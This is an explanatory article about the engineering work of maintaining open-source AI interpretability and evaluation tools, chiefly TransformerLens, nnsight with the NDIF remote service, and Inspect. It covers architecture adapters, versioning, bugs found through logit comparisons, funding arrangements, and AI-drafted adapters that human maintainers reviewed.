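# Engineering careers maintaining open-source AI safety research tools

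## The shared tools and what it means to maintain them

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Those experiments depend on software that a fairly small number of engineers write and maintain. Most of that software is open source, so anyone may read, change and use the code for free. Five projects recur across the field. TransformerLens and nnsight are code libraries for looking inside a model. NDIF is a service that runs nnsight experiments on models too large for most researchers' own computers. Inspect is a framework for testing what models can do, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests written for it.

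### Looking inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers to compute a score for every token that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so researchers need access to the activations. They can get it through a hook, which is a point in the running model where their own code can read activations or change them before the calculation continues.

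A January 2023 tutorial, *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, presents a short experiment using TransformerLens and GPT-2 small, an old model that runs in a free online notebook. Given the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", GPT-2 ranks a few verbs highest as the next word, with "Hart" close behind and well ahead of any other name. The experimenter then runs the model on the same prompt with the surname changed to Carroll and saves the activations from that run.

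The model then processes the first sentence again, with a hook after the seventh of its twelve layers. The hook replaces the list of 768 numbers at the position of "Hart" with the list saved from the Carroll run. Although the text still reads "Hart", "Carroll" now ranks near the top of the predictions and "Hart" falls to rank 1,920, so at that depth those 768 numbers held the crucial information about the surname. Repeating this swap, which researchers call activation patching, at every layer and word shows where the model holds that information. It stays at the position of "Hart" for most of the calculation and moves to the final word mostly around layer 10, in time for the prediction.

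The experiment is short because TransformerLens handles the tedious part. It loads the model, gives the point after the seventh layer a fixed name and stores the activations under that name. Without it, the researcher would have to find the equivalent point in each model's own code, which differs between model families. TransformerLens now covers more than 9,000 models in over 50 families. Neel Nanda created it, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it.

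nnsight, from a group based mainly at Northeastern University in the United States, does a similar job in a different way. The researcher writes ordinary Python describing what to read or overwrite, and the library carries out those steps as the model computes. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page on the Python package index, it works with any model written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. NDIF, short for National Deep Inference Fabric, is the same group's remote service. It keeps large models loaded on shared machines, and a user sends an experiment there by adding `remote=True` to the nnsight code.

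SAELens and Neuronpedia are two related projects that come up often. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into parts that people may find easier to interpret. An older project description, preserved as Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*, recommends SAELens for this and says it is built on TransformerLens. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring interpretability results. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* points readers there for then-unanalysed diagrams of a model's internal steps.

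### Testing what a model can do

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a defined score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created Inspect for writing and running evaluations and released it as open source in May 2024. The *Inspect* documentation describes the tool's unit, the task, as a combination of a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that produces the model's answers, and a scorer that grades them.

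One of the smallest examples in the institute's documentation has a dataset of one question, which is whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt". The target answer is "Yes". The solver gives the model a tool that lists files and then calls the model, and the scorer checks whether the reply contains the target. Since the tool runs commands on a computer, the task also specifies a sandbox, an isolated computing environment (here a Docker container) in which Inspect has placed the file. A model that guessed "Yes" without using the tool would pass, which is fine for a demonstration but would be a flaw in a real evaluation.

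Real evaluations have the same parts. In a capture-the-flag exercise from the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, the model gets a shell and Python on a Linux machine where a secret string is hidden. The solver is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, sees the result and tries again. It is limited to three attempts at an answer and 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the model's submission contains the secret string.

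Small decisions by the framework's developers affect other people's results. When grading an answer takes judgement, Inspect can have a model do it. Unless the user names another grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Thousands of lines of research code may inherit a default like that, and the developers have to choose it, document it and defend it when users object.

Inspect Evals is a collection of tests that saves researchers from writing each one themselves. It covers coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, deception and much else, and a user can run any test with a single command. According to its package page (UK AI Security Institute, *Inspect Evals*, 2026), the project began in 2024 with contributions from the institute, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains it.

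### Why researchers outside the laboratories built their own

The large AI companies had internal tools of this kind first. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described Garçon, which Anthropic used for its interpretability work. A researcher can attach hooks to a small model in a notebook on one machine, but a large model may not fit on one machine, and then there is no obvious way to do the same. Garçon ran the model on a server and exposed named "probe points" inside it. A researcher wrote a short function and sent it to the server, which ran it at the chosen point and kept whatever the function saved.

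Garçon was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. The team used it for essentially all of its interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues published a description of the tool and offered to talk to other laboratories that wanted something similar, but their implementation depended closely on Anthropic's model code and infrastructure.

Nanda, the second author, left Anthropic and tried independent research. He writes on the TransformerLens front page that he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" because there was good free software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He wrote TransformerLens to fill that gap, and the project credits Garçon's interface as the inspiration for its core features. He says he meant it for people without an industry job or much computing power,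 working on small models in free notebooks.

That left the large models out of reach. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues compared the models that interpretability papers study with the best ones available and found a growing gap. Even when a company publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), few research groups have the machines to run the largest models or the engineers to split them across many processors. NDIF addresses this much as Garçon did inside Anthropic, with long-running servers that several people share. On an ordinary computing cluster, the time to set up an experiment grows almost in proportion to the model's size, because the researcher must first load the weights. NDIF already has them loaded. The developers made these measurements themselves, but it is hard to doubt that keeping the weights loaded saves time.

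Evaluation has the same history of duplicated effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes much of the infrastructure behind serious testing as "invisible, rarely documented" and rebuilt from scratch by every team. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, gave up its own internal framework for Inspect. A group that moves all its tests onto another team's code depends on that team to keep maintaining it, and *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives, as part of the reasoning for the switch, Apollo's confidence that the Inspect team would do so "for at least a few years".

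### Building and maintaining

Writing the first version of a tool is a project that ends. Garçon's thousand lines of code were such a project, as was Nanda's work on TransformerLens before other people installed it. Maintenance begins when other people's work depends on the code, and it has no natural stopping point.

A maintainer of a shared software project has the authority and duty to review changes, fix faults and publish releases. A contributor supplies a change without being responsible for the whole project. The change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer must review before merging it into the shared code. A release is a numbered version that the maintainers publish for everyone to install. NDIF's *What's Changed*, the notes to version 0.2.12 of nnsight, describes an ordinary release with six pull requests from four people. They include a fix for the way the library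 handles batches of inputs, a new tutorial, and an update to the project's front page by a first-time contributor.

Under semantic versioning, a release number such as 3.1.2 has a major, a minor and a patch part, and maintainers may break users' existing code only in a new major version. For example, TransformerLens 2.0 removed a feature for working with sparse autoencoders, whose functions were moving to SAELens. Version 3 redesigned the library and deprecated the old way of loading a model, which still works but which the maintainers advise against and may remove later. People on older versions of Python can request any version 2 release to avoid version 3. Semantic versioning gives no such guarantee below version 1.0, so the release number alone gives less protection to users of nnsight (0.8.4) and Inspect Evals (0.30.0).

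Much of the recurring work comes from the new models that companies and universities keep publishing. Each new design needs an architecture adapter, which is code that maps one family of models onto the tool's common names and hooks, and maintainers decide how fully to support it. For example, the TransformerLens maintainers wrote adapters, with 81 tests, for two generations of Mamba, a family of language models that departs from the usual transformer design. Their standard checking suite still cannot cover Mamba because it was written for models with a transformer's parts. They have put off rewriting it until similar models become a priority or a user asks.

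A tool's dependencies, the other software it relies on, change on their own schedule. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal from autumn 2025, reports that evaluations stopped working when software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0. It also describes a worse case, in which an evaluation keeps running but behaves differently and nobody notices. Users report a crash within hours, but a silent change can lead to wrong numbers in papers. Some conflicts remain unresolved. One science evaluation in the collection does not run on Python 3.13 or later because a package it needs is only installed on older versions.

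Users also create work by reporting bugs, asking for features and sending pull requests, and a popular tool gets more of all three. Inspect Evals held more than 70 evaluations when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) described it that July, more than 90 by September and, on the institute's more recent count, over 200. Arcadia Impact, which managed the project at the time, wrote in a funding proposal that growing numbers of users and contributors were increasing the maintenance work, often through pull requests that needed review. Arcadia had reason to stress the load because it was asking for money, but its account is plausible. Somebody has to keep each contributed evaluation running, and Arcadia's engineers often started from research code that was never meant for heavy use.

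Documentation also goes out of date. The Alex Hart tutorial loads its model with a command that TransformerLens has since deprecated. The recommended replacement leaves some of the model's internal numbers in a different form by default, so a reader who switches may get different activations. The maintainers have written a migration guide and added a compatibility setting for these readers. NDIF now also publishes instructions for AI coding agents that write nnsight code for researchers, and these have to stay current along with the documentation for humans.

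### Who pays for the work

Engineers who do this for a living are paid in four main ways. Some receive a personal stipend, a fixed grant that covers their living costs for a set period without employing them. Others work on university staff, as with nnsight and NDIF. Others hold government posts. Allaire (2024), for example, described Inspect in *Case Study* while leading its development as a staff engineer at the UK institute. Still others work for nonprofits, as with Inspect Evals.

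Maintainers are not always employed by whoever funds their work. Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals under contract to the UK institute, and the engineers who reviewed the pull requests were mostly contractors. Several were in Australia, and some worked on it for only a few hours a week alongside other jobs. Much of the money came from the British government, but Arcadia paid some contractors out of its own budget, and private grantmakers added transitional funding when the government contract fell short of what the team said it needed.

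## Maintaining a code library: TransformerLens

Bryce Meyer took over as primary maintainer of TransformerLens at the start of April 2024, working part time. Many of the open pull requests had waited quite some time for a reply. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he and the contributors dealt with all the open requests in his first month. They merged about 30, from about 20 people. Some of these let users load Mixtral and Llama 3, which were new at the time.

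A maintainer who accepts a change also has to maintain it. The changes accepted that month included the sparse-autoencoder feature that Meyer later removed in version 2.0. The issue tracker, where users report faults and ask for features, was still full. He planned to sort every entry into a category the following month and fix the easy ones.

While updating old demonstration notebooks, Meyer found that code written for version 1.0 could fail on version 1.17, because earlier developers had renamed parts of the library without issuing a new major version. He decided that tracking down every such change was probably a poor use of his time, so he called the next release 2.0 and promised to follow semantic versioning from then on. If he renamed something in future, the old name would keep working until the next major version.

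The project built its documentation website from the branch that received every new change, so the site described functions missing from the latest release. Meyer set up a separate development branch and updated the main one only for releases. He also split the tests into unit tests, which check one function in isolation, and integration tests, which check how the library works with other software. If the unit tests pass and the integration tests fail, the maintainer knows roughly where to look.

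*transformer-lens*, the library's page on the Python package site piwheels, lists at least 24 releases between June 2024 and June 2025, or about one every two weeks. Some were tiny, such as version 2.9.1, which came three days after 2.9.0 and only adjusted the library's dependencies after a change in third-party software.

### One implementation for every model family

Meyer talked to about a dozen users in his first weeks. One of their most common complaints was that TransformerLens did not support the model they wanted to study, a limitation caused by the library's original design.

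Versions 1 and 2 ran every model through the library's own transformer, a class named `HookedTransformer`, instead of the company's own code for the model. Developers had to fit each new model family into this class. When a user loaded Llama, for example, TransformerLens fetched the weights from Hugging Face, rearranged them into its own layout and ran them through `HookedTransformer`. Because the hooks had the same names in every model, researchers could write an experiment once, for GPT-2 for example, and run it on any supported model. Jonah Larson, who became primary maintainer in February 2026, calls this "a beautiful design in theory" in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), but names adding new models as the biggest pain point of both versions.

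Developers had to do this work one model family at a time. Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a copy of the project's change log, lists separate pull requests for Phi, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma in version 1.15.0. Model families differ in small ways, and a developer who overlooks a difference may get no warning.

Llama models keep track of word order by taking some of their internal numbers in pairs and rotating each pair through an angle that depends on the word's position. With *d* numbers in all, pair *i* at position *p* turns through *p* · *b*^(−2*i*/*d*), where *b* is a constant called the rotary base. If the library has the wrong value of *b*, the program still runs and predicts words, but the predictions and activations are off. TransformerLens had this fault. According to its *Releases*, version 2.8.1 set the correct rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models in October 2024, the next release brought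 several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's software and fixed strange outputs from the Bloom family, and version 2.15.1 corrected the Llama rotation again. People who had used the affected models in earlier versions had been studying something slightly different from what the models' developers published, though the release notes do not give the size of the difference.

Maintainers look for such faults by comparing logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. They run the same text through TransformerLens and Hugging Face's implementation and subtract one set of scores from the other. In 2024 Meyer wanted everyone who contributed a new model to submit this comparison. He thought that was a lot to ask without help, so he planned a small tool to produce it. He also wanted to store the scores and recompute them from time to time to check whether later changes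 to the library had shifted them. Version 2.8.1 included a contributor's comparison notebook.

Automated tests already ran on the smaller models of each family, but even the smallest Llama, with seven billion parameters, was too large for them. Meyer's best guess was to test on a miniature Llama with random weights, which would have the right structure but no training. He noted that this would be less accurate than testing on the full model, and the limitation caused a problem for the project two years later.

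A mismatch can occur even when nobody has made a mistake. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts are chosen, and the final scores (logits) then move much more than the rounding alone would explain. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the error of Mixtral's logits when the model runs at half precision. That is small, since a change of 0.002 in one logit alters the odds between two candidate words by about 0.2 percent, but someone still has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

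Adding a model family to the old design could involve repeated corrections, as it did with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the project's front page as of early September 2026, lists the steps. The contributors added the first two OLMo models and then had to correct the dimensions of the larger one. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts version, they reimplemented code from an older pull request and switched off a start marker that TransformerLens would otherwise have added to the text. They also added a missing normalisation step, which rescales a list of activations to keep it within a workable range, and corrected the type of another. OLMo 2 normalises after the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, so they had to change the code to match.

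A long run of repairs to type checks, formatting and demonstration notebooks followed. The log lists six co-authors. Part of the code came from pull request 718, which must have been open by October 2024, because pull request 725 went out in a release that month. The maintainers merged the combined work around March 2026. The work probably sat idle for much of that time, but researchers who wanted to study OLMo through TransformerLens still had to wait.

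### Wrapping the original model

Meyer had listed three possible solutions in 2024: writing a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, letting people publish support for new models as separate plugins, or keeping the single implementation and making it more configurable. He thought it very likely that none would be the final answer. The project adopted the wrapper, along with the plugins.

An earlier proposal for this work is on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects. When it was written, the proof of concept existed and a beta version was expected within two months. Version 3.0, which added `TransformerBridge`, came out on 17 April 2026. Larson, who finished the release and credits Meyer with the design, describes more than a year of work before it came out.

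A user loads a model with a command such as `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")`. The library reads the name of the model's architecture from its configuration file on Hugging Face and looks that name up in a list of architecture adapters. As TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains, the library also searches the user's other installed packages for adapters, so a research group can publish its own without asking the maintainers to merge anything. The library keeps Hugging Face's code and the published weights for the model, and uses the adapter to find the parts that researchers care about. It wraps each part in a component with hooks on its input and output. The researcher then reads and changes activations much as before.

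An adapter therefore consists mostly of a translation table. Some of the entries in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* are these:

| Part of the model | Common name | Name in a Llama-style model | Name in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts tokens to numbers | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| Stack of layers | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
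| Attention (moves information between words) | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Attention's query, key and value weights | `q`, `k`, `v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `c_attn` (all three in one block) |
| Converts the result to logits | `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

An adapter also sets a few configuration values, such as whether the model uses rotary positions, and gives rules for reshaping the weights. For many recent models, most of this already exists. For example, the OLMo 3 adapter, in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo3 module*, inherits everything from the OLMo 2 adapter. Unlike in OLMo 2, a word in some OLMo 3 layers can attend only to a limited window of text, but Hugging Face's code handles this, so the table stays the same. Under the old design, someone would have had to make sure that `HookedTransformer` handled the window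 correctly.

One adapter can also cover models that differ more than that. *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, by huseyincavusbi, proposed a single adapter for four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, one of which uses a mixture of experts. The adapter sets up the extra parts only when the configuration specifies them.

Writing an adapter from scratch still takes skill. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* expects contributors to be able to read a model's source code, trace a calculation through it and recognise which variants of attention and normalisation the model uses. They must then register the adapter in four places in the code and, according to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, run a test to confirm that the four agree. Finally, they run a verification suite that compares the adapter's output with the original model's.

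Larson reports that TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and that version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The architecture count is the better measure of the engineering work, because one adapter adds support for every Hugging Face model that shares the architecture, including the many retrained variants. The model count is also less informative because a model counts as supported before anyone has tried it.

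The bridge still reimplements some code. Researchers often want to see inside the attention calculation at points where Hugging Face's code offers no hook, so for many models the bridge recomputes that part itself, and the old kind of mistake can return. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models use rotary positions, as Llama does, but they pair neighbouring numbers, while Llama pairs numbers from the two halves of the list. The bridge used Llama's pairing for ERNIE, which made the logits wrong by as much as 13.6, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of several hundred thousand. A comparison with Hugging Face revealed the problem, and the developers added support for both conventions. For some other models, they leave attention entirely to the original code, which is safer but limits researchers to the hooks that the original structure allows.

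### What the redesign cost

The biggest change for users concerns the weights, which `HookedTransformer` altered on loading. It merged the learned scaling factors of each normalisation step into the neighbouring weights and subtracted averages that don't affect the model's predictions. For example, subtracting the same number *c* from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term *e^x* in the calculation by the same factor *e*^(−*c*).

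Interpretability researchers like the altered form because it simplifies some analyses, such as direct logit attribution, which divides a word's final score among the parts of the model that contributed to it. `TransformerBridge` leaves the weights as the model's developers published them, so its output matches Hugging Face's. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that direct logit attribution gives wrong answers on these raw weights.

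Researchers can restore the old form by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading a model, but they will see no error message if they forget. The maintainers tell users never to call it twice on the same model, and the only way to undo it is to load the model again. The new default is defensible because a wrapper ought to behave like the thing it wraps, and it makes checking against Hugging Face simpler. But it burdens people with working code who follow the advice to switch. Those who keep the old loading command will still get the old numbers for now.

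The hooks also have new names. The hook for the activations entering the first layer, for example, used to be `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work because the maintainers keep aliases for them. Larson writes that these aliases "have a real maintenance cost" and that he may remove them in version 4.0. While the aliases remain, every developer who changes a hook has to consider both sets of names.

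At launch, the bridge lacked a few `HookedTransformer` options, such as spreading a large model over several graphics processors or loading only its first few layers. The developers asked people who relied on these options to describe their use cases so that they could design replacements. Larson planned to support multiple processors within three months, and the project merged a change for it in July or August 2026, roughly on schedule.

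The maintainers support two ways of loading a model. In April Larson described removing the older one, `HookedTransformer`, in the next major version as an intention, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now presents the removal as settled. Until then, the old code still needs maintenance. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the project's tests ran only 66 percent of the statements in its main file in May. The tests don't check the other third, and they can miss errors in the lines they do run.

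Having two designs also split development, with Meyer and Larson building version 3 on one branch while contributors kept sending fixes and new models to another. As a result, the OLMo contributors had to rework their pull request for version 3 near the end and restore changes lost when they combined the branches. Larson merged the branches at the release and moved the project to a different package manager in the same cycle, so contributors had to rebuild their working set-up.

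The redesign also makes TransformerLens more dependent on Hugging Face. Around March 2026 the maintainers merged support for version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, while keeping version 4 working. Version 5 had changed how a function turns tokens back into text, moved a setting for rotary positions and dropped an environment variable. An adapter consists largely of Hugging Face's internal names, which can change. Over the summer the developers had to correct the names of Mamba's layers again, for version 5.13. The redesign is probably still worthwhile, since fixing a name takes far less time than rewriting a model, but the maintainers do not control when fixes are needed.

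### Drafting adapters with Claude

In the April post, Larson wrote that he was building a tool with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A contributor would supply the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and Claude would draft the foundation of an adapter. He hoped this might lead to automating adapters altogether.

Over the summer, after two end-to-end trials, the project merged a set of instructions that AI coding agents can follow to add support for a model. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run them by typing `/add-model-support` followed by the model's name. In July or August the project also merged a single pull request containing dozens of adapters, most of them with Claude Fable 5 as the named co-author. They cover a range of models, including Llama 4, translation models and RWKV, a design without ordinary attention.

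By early September TransformerLens listed more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families, up from 9,000 models in April. Its verification suite also covered Mamba, which it could not test in June, and several hybrids that combine Mamba-like layers with attention.

As of its July 2026 scan, the project had used the suite to verify 1,109 of its 15,585 supported models, about 7 percent. Models in the same family share an adapter, so a successful check on one is decent evidence that the others work too. The testers ran the checks on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For the largest families, they could test only miniature versions with random weights.

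Meyer had worried about this kind of test in 2024, and it later missed a bug in how TransformerLens handled the Trinity models from Arcee AI, an American company. The miniature version passed every check on structure and numerical agreement. The testers then tried a real Trinity model with six billion parameters. In compatibility mode its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 10.87 instead of 2.34. Trinity normalises the output of each part of a layer before adding it back, so merging the scaling factors into the weights changes what the model computes. The miniature version's random weights had hidden this. The developers switched off the merging for the Trinity family and added a test for it.

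A code review caught two other faults in compatibility mode. Models of the GLM family crashed, and StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, gave slightly wrong probabilities with no warning. The test suite had missed both because its only tests of compatibility mode compare a model with the old `HookedTransformer`, and the testers had turned that comparison off. By the time of the review, two StarCoder2 models were already on the verified list.

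The work on the new adapters also turned up old bugs. Some MPT models would not load, although the project had an MPT adapter and had verified 11 models with it. The newer files named the architecture `MptForCausalLM`, and the library recognised only `MPTForCausalLM`. The existing test missed this because it built its model directly, without looking up the name. Another bug affected every model that uses dropout, a training technique that randomly ignores some activations. The bridge left dropout on when it should have been off, so the same input could give different results on different runs, which would have been hard to trace during an experiment.

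Some failures had nothing to do with the adapters. One of Google's LongT5 models passed 233 of 234 component checks and failed the other because the published file lacks the final layer, so Hugging Face fills it with new random numbers at every load. Someone has to work this out before deciding that the adapter is fine. The explanation comes from a change log that Claude co-wrote about its own work, so it calls for some caution, although anyone can rerun the checks.

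Repetition was another problem. Six adapters for related translation, summarisation and dialogue models described the same block structure, and after a review the developers replaced 948 lines with 282. They made similar cuts across dozens of other adapters, including many that predated the big pull request. Adapters have become easy to draft, so maintainers now spend more of their effort reading code and deciding whether it is right.

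A smaller pull request from August shows what that reading involves. A contributor, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author, wrote code to load saved results from an interpretability method called the Jacobian lens. The code went through three rounds of changes in response to Larson's review. The first version looked for the number of processed texts under the wrong label, so it would have read zero and rejected genuine files. Its test used the same label, so it could not catch the mistake. The contributor fixed this by copying the original software's file format into the test.

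## Maintaining a library and a live service: nnsight and NDIF

Users install TransformerLens and run it on their own machines. nnsight works that way too, but the Northeastern University team that maintains it also operates NDIF, a small computing facility that has to be up whenever a researcher sends it an experiment.

### How an experiment runs

nnsight needs no architecture adapters. It wraps a model's existing code, and the researcher reaches any part of the model under the name its developers gave it. To do this, the researcher opens a tracing context, which is a block of Python that starts with `with model.trace(...)`, and writes inside it what to read or change. In the current version, the Alex Hart experiment could look like this:

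```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("Her name was Alex Carroll. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex"):
    carroll = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, 4].save()

with model.trace("Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex"):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, 4] = carroll
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
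```

Python counts from zero, so `h[6]` is the seventh layer and position 4 is the surname. The first block saves the 768 numbers for "Carroll". The second replaces the numbers for "Hart" with them and saves the resulting logits. The researcher has to call `.save()` on any value needed after a block ends, because nnsight discards the rest.

Each block refers to numbers that the model has not computed yet. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, nnsight solved this by recording the researcher's instructions in an "intervention graph" and carrying them out later.

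A model's calculation is a graph, *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* is the set of values, *A* is the set of operations that turn some values into others, and *E* is the set of arrows connecting values and operations. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*). Two sets of extra arrows join the graphs. The getters, *G* ⊆ *V* × *A′*, carry values from the model into the edit, and the setters, *S* ⊆ *V′* × *A*, carry the results back. In the second block above, one getter takes the seventh layer's output to an operation that overwrites one position, and one setter passes the result to the eighth layer.

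The joined graph must not contain a loop. For every getter from *v* to *a′* and every setter from *v′* to *a*, there can be no path from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*. For example, a researcher can't use the output of layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5.

Because the graph was only data, nnsight could save it as a JSON file and send it to another computer, which is how `remote=True` worked. Remote execution matters most for the largest models. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights alone need at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. NDIF splits such a model into shards, each holding a slice of the weights.

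In the 2025 design, a request went to a front-end server, which passed it to the first shard of the requested model. That shard sent the complete graph to all the others, and the shards together ran the model with the researcher's edits. The first shard gathered the results and put them in a store. The researcher's computer then received a message that they were ready and downloaded only the saved values.

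Several people could share one loaded model because nobody's graph altered it permanently. Each edit applied only to its own run, and a user who wanted to change the weights worked on a copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's Garçon, whose users could run arbitrary code. That made sharing a model unsafe, so every user needed a separate copy, which is expensive.

### The speed tests

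The paper reports three comparisons. In each, the developers timed activation patching on 32 sentences from a standard dataset.

The first compared nnsight with TransformerLens and two other libraries, pyvene and baukit, on a single machine with four high-end processors. Loading Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds with nnsight, 4.5 with baukit, 5.7 with pyvene and 21 with TransformerLens. The developers attributed TransformerLens's slower loading to converting the weights into a common format, so it may load faster now that `TransformerBridge` does not convert them. Patching took about a third of a second on Llama with all four libraries. Although the paper describes their speeds as comparable, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others on the much smaller GPT2-XL. The developers advised choosing a library for its features, and these results support that advice for the larger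 models.

The second comparison was between running nnsight on a local machine and running it through NDIF, using OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF saved the loading time and, for models of 3 billion parameters or more, also made patching faster. For smaller models, the delay from sending the request and the results, which was about the same for every model, outweighed the gain.

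The third comparison was against Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each host a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals users have to download the activations, change them locally and upload them again, while NDIF changes them on the server. The developers ran private copies of both systems on one processor. This compares the designs fairly, but it leaves out the time that users of a shared service spend waiting behind other people's requests.

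### Replacing the graph

Since version 0.5, which was out by September 2025, nnsight no longer builds an intervention graph from recorded operations. According to the NNsight guide for AI coding agents, as of April 2026, when Python reaches a tracing context, nnsight skips over it, takes the text of the code inside, compiles it and runs it in a worker thread, a second line of execution within the same program. The model then starts its calculation. When the researcher's code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer and a hook passes it the actual numbers. The model then pauses until the thread requests another value or finishes.

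The most likely reason for the change is that the graph was awkward to write for and debug. While nnsight was recording, activations existed only as placeholders, so a researcher could not simply print one or write "if this number is above 10, do that". Both now work as they do in any Python program. The team had also wrapped all 217 basic PyTorch operations so that nnsight could record them, whereas the worker thread just runs them. *vLLM Lens* (2026), which describes a rival tool, reports that the tool's developers found the graph approach challenging to debug.

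The new design has its own pitfalls, which the guide covers at length. Code has to ask for layers in the order in which the model runs them. If it asks for layer 5 and then layer 2, the run fails because layer 2 has already run. A loop over every word the model generates is worse if it has no upper limit, because nnsight never runs the code after the loop and issues only a warning. When two prompts are processed together and one uses the other's activations from the same layer, as in activation patching, the code needs an explicit synchronisation point.

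Errors would also be hard to trace, because the code that fails is a compiled copy running in another thread. nnsight therefore rewrites each error report to show the line in the researcher's own file. This is another feature the maintainers have to keep working.

nnsight's decision to leave models as they are causes some trouble. In the April guide, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, a bundle of several items, and the activations are the first item, `output[0]`. NDIF now says on the project's package page that the layer returns the activations directly, probably because the underlying model code changed. In the new form, `output[0]` holds the activations for the first prompt in the batch, so an old script that sets `output[0][:]` to zero for ten prompts would now change only one of them, with no error message. The TransformerLens maintainers handle this sort of problem when they write adapters,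 but nnsight users mostly have to notice it themselves.

nnsight's convenience also costs the maintainers some work. Users can write `.save()` after any Python object only because a small component written in C adds that method to all of them. Adding and removing the method slows the program slightly, so version 0.5.13 let users switch it off, and the April guide recommends `nnsight.save(x)` instead. Compiled components also have to match the user's system. Version 0.8.4 consists of 24 prebuilt files for different versions of Python and different operating systems, plus the source code.

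The library changed quickly after the redesign, according to NDIF's release notes. The team published ten versions between 29 September 2025 and 13 January 2026, two of them on the same day in November. Version 0.5.14 alone had 59 commits (sets of saved changes), which changed 37 files. It added a guide of about 1,800 lines for AI agents and a technical description of about 3,800 lines.

### What running a service adds

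People can go back to the previous release of nnsight if a new one has a bug, but a bug in NDIF can stop work for everyone using the service at once, and they can only wait for the team to fix it.

When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded NDIF in 2024, the developers announced in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, that they would hire engineers to build and scale the service. Northeastern University's *Principal Research Software Engineer*, one of that year's advertisements, is for someone to build and maintain a system that can handle many requests from researchers. The university's *Research Software Engineer* lists almost the same duties for a much less experienced person. The senior post mainly adds implementing the latest methods for running one model across many processors.

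Both advertisements list these parts of the system:

- scheduling, which decides when each request runs
- routing, which sends it to the right machines
- quota management, which limits how much any one person can use
- authentication and authorisation, which establish who someone is and what they may do
- telemetry and log analysis, which show the engineers how the system is behaving

The engineers also handle security, privacy, load testing and web development. They run the pipeline that tests and deploys new code, sort bug reports, write release notes, and work with researchers to add the models they need. These duties come from job advertisements, so the actual work may differ, but most of them correspond to something an NDIF user encounters.

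Researchers first register for a free key, which nnsight sends with each request, as NDIF's *Get Started* explains. NDIF checks the key and queues the request for the chosen model. nnsight then shows the user when NDIF has passed the request to the machines, when it is running and when the results are ready.

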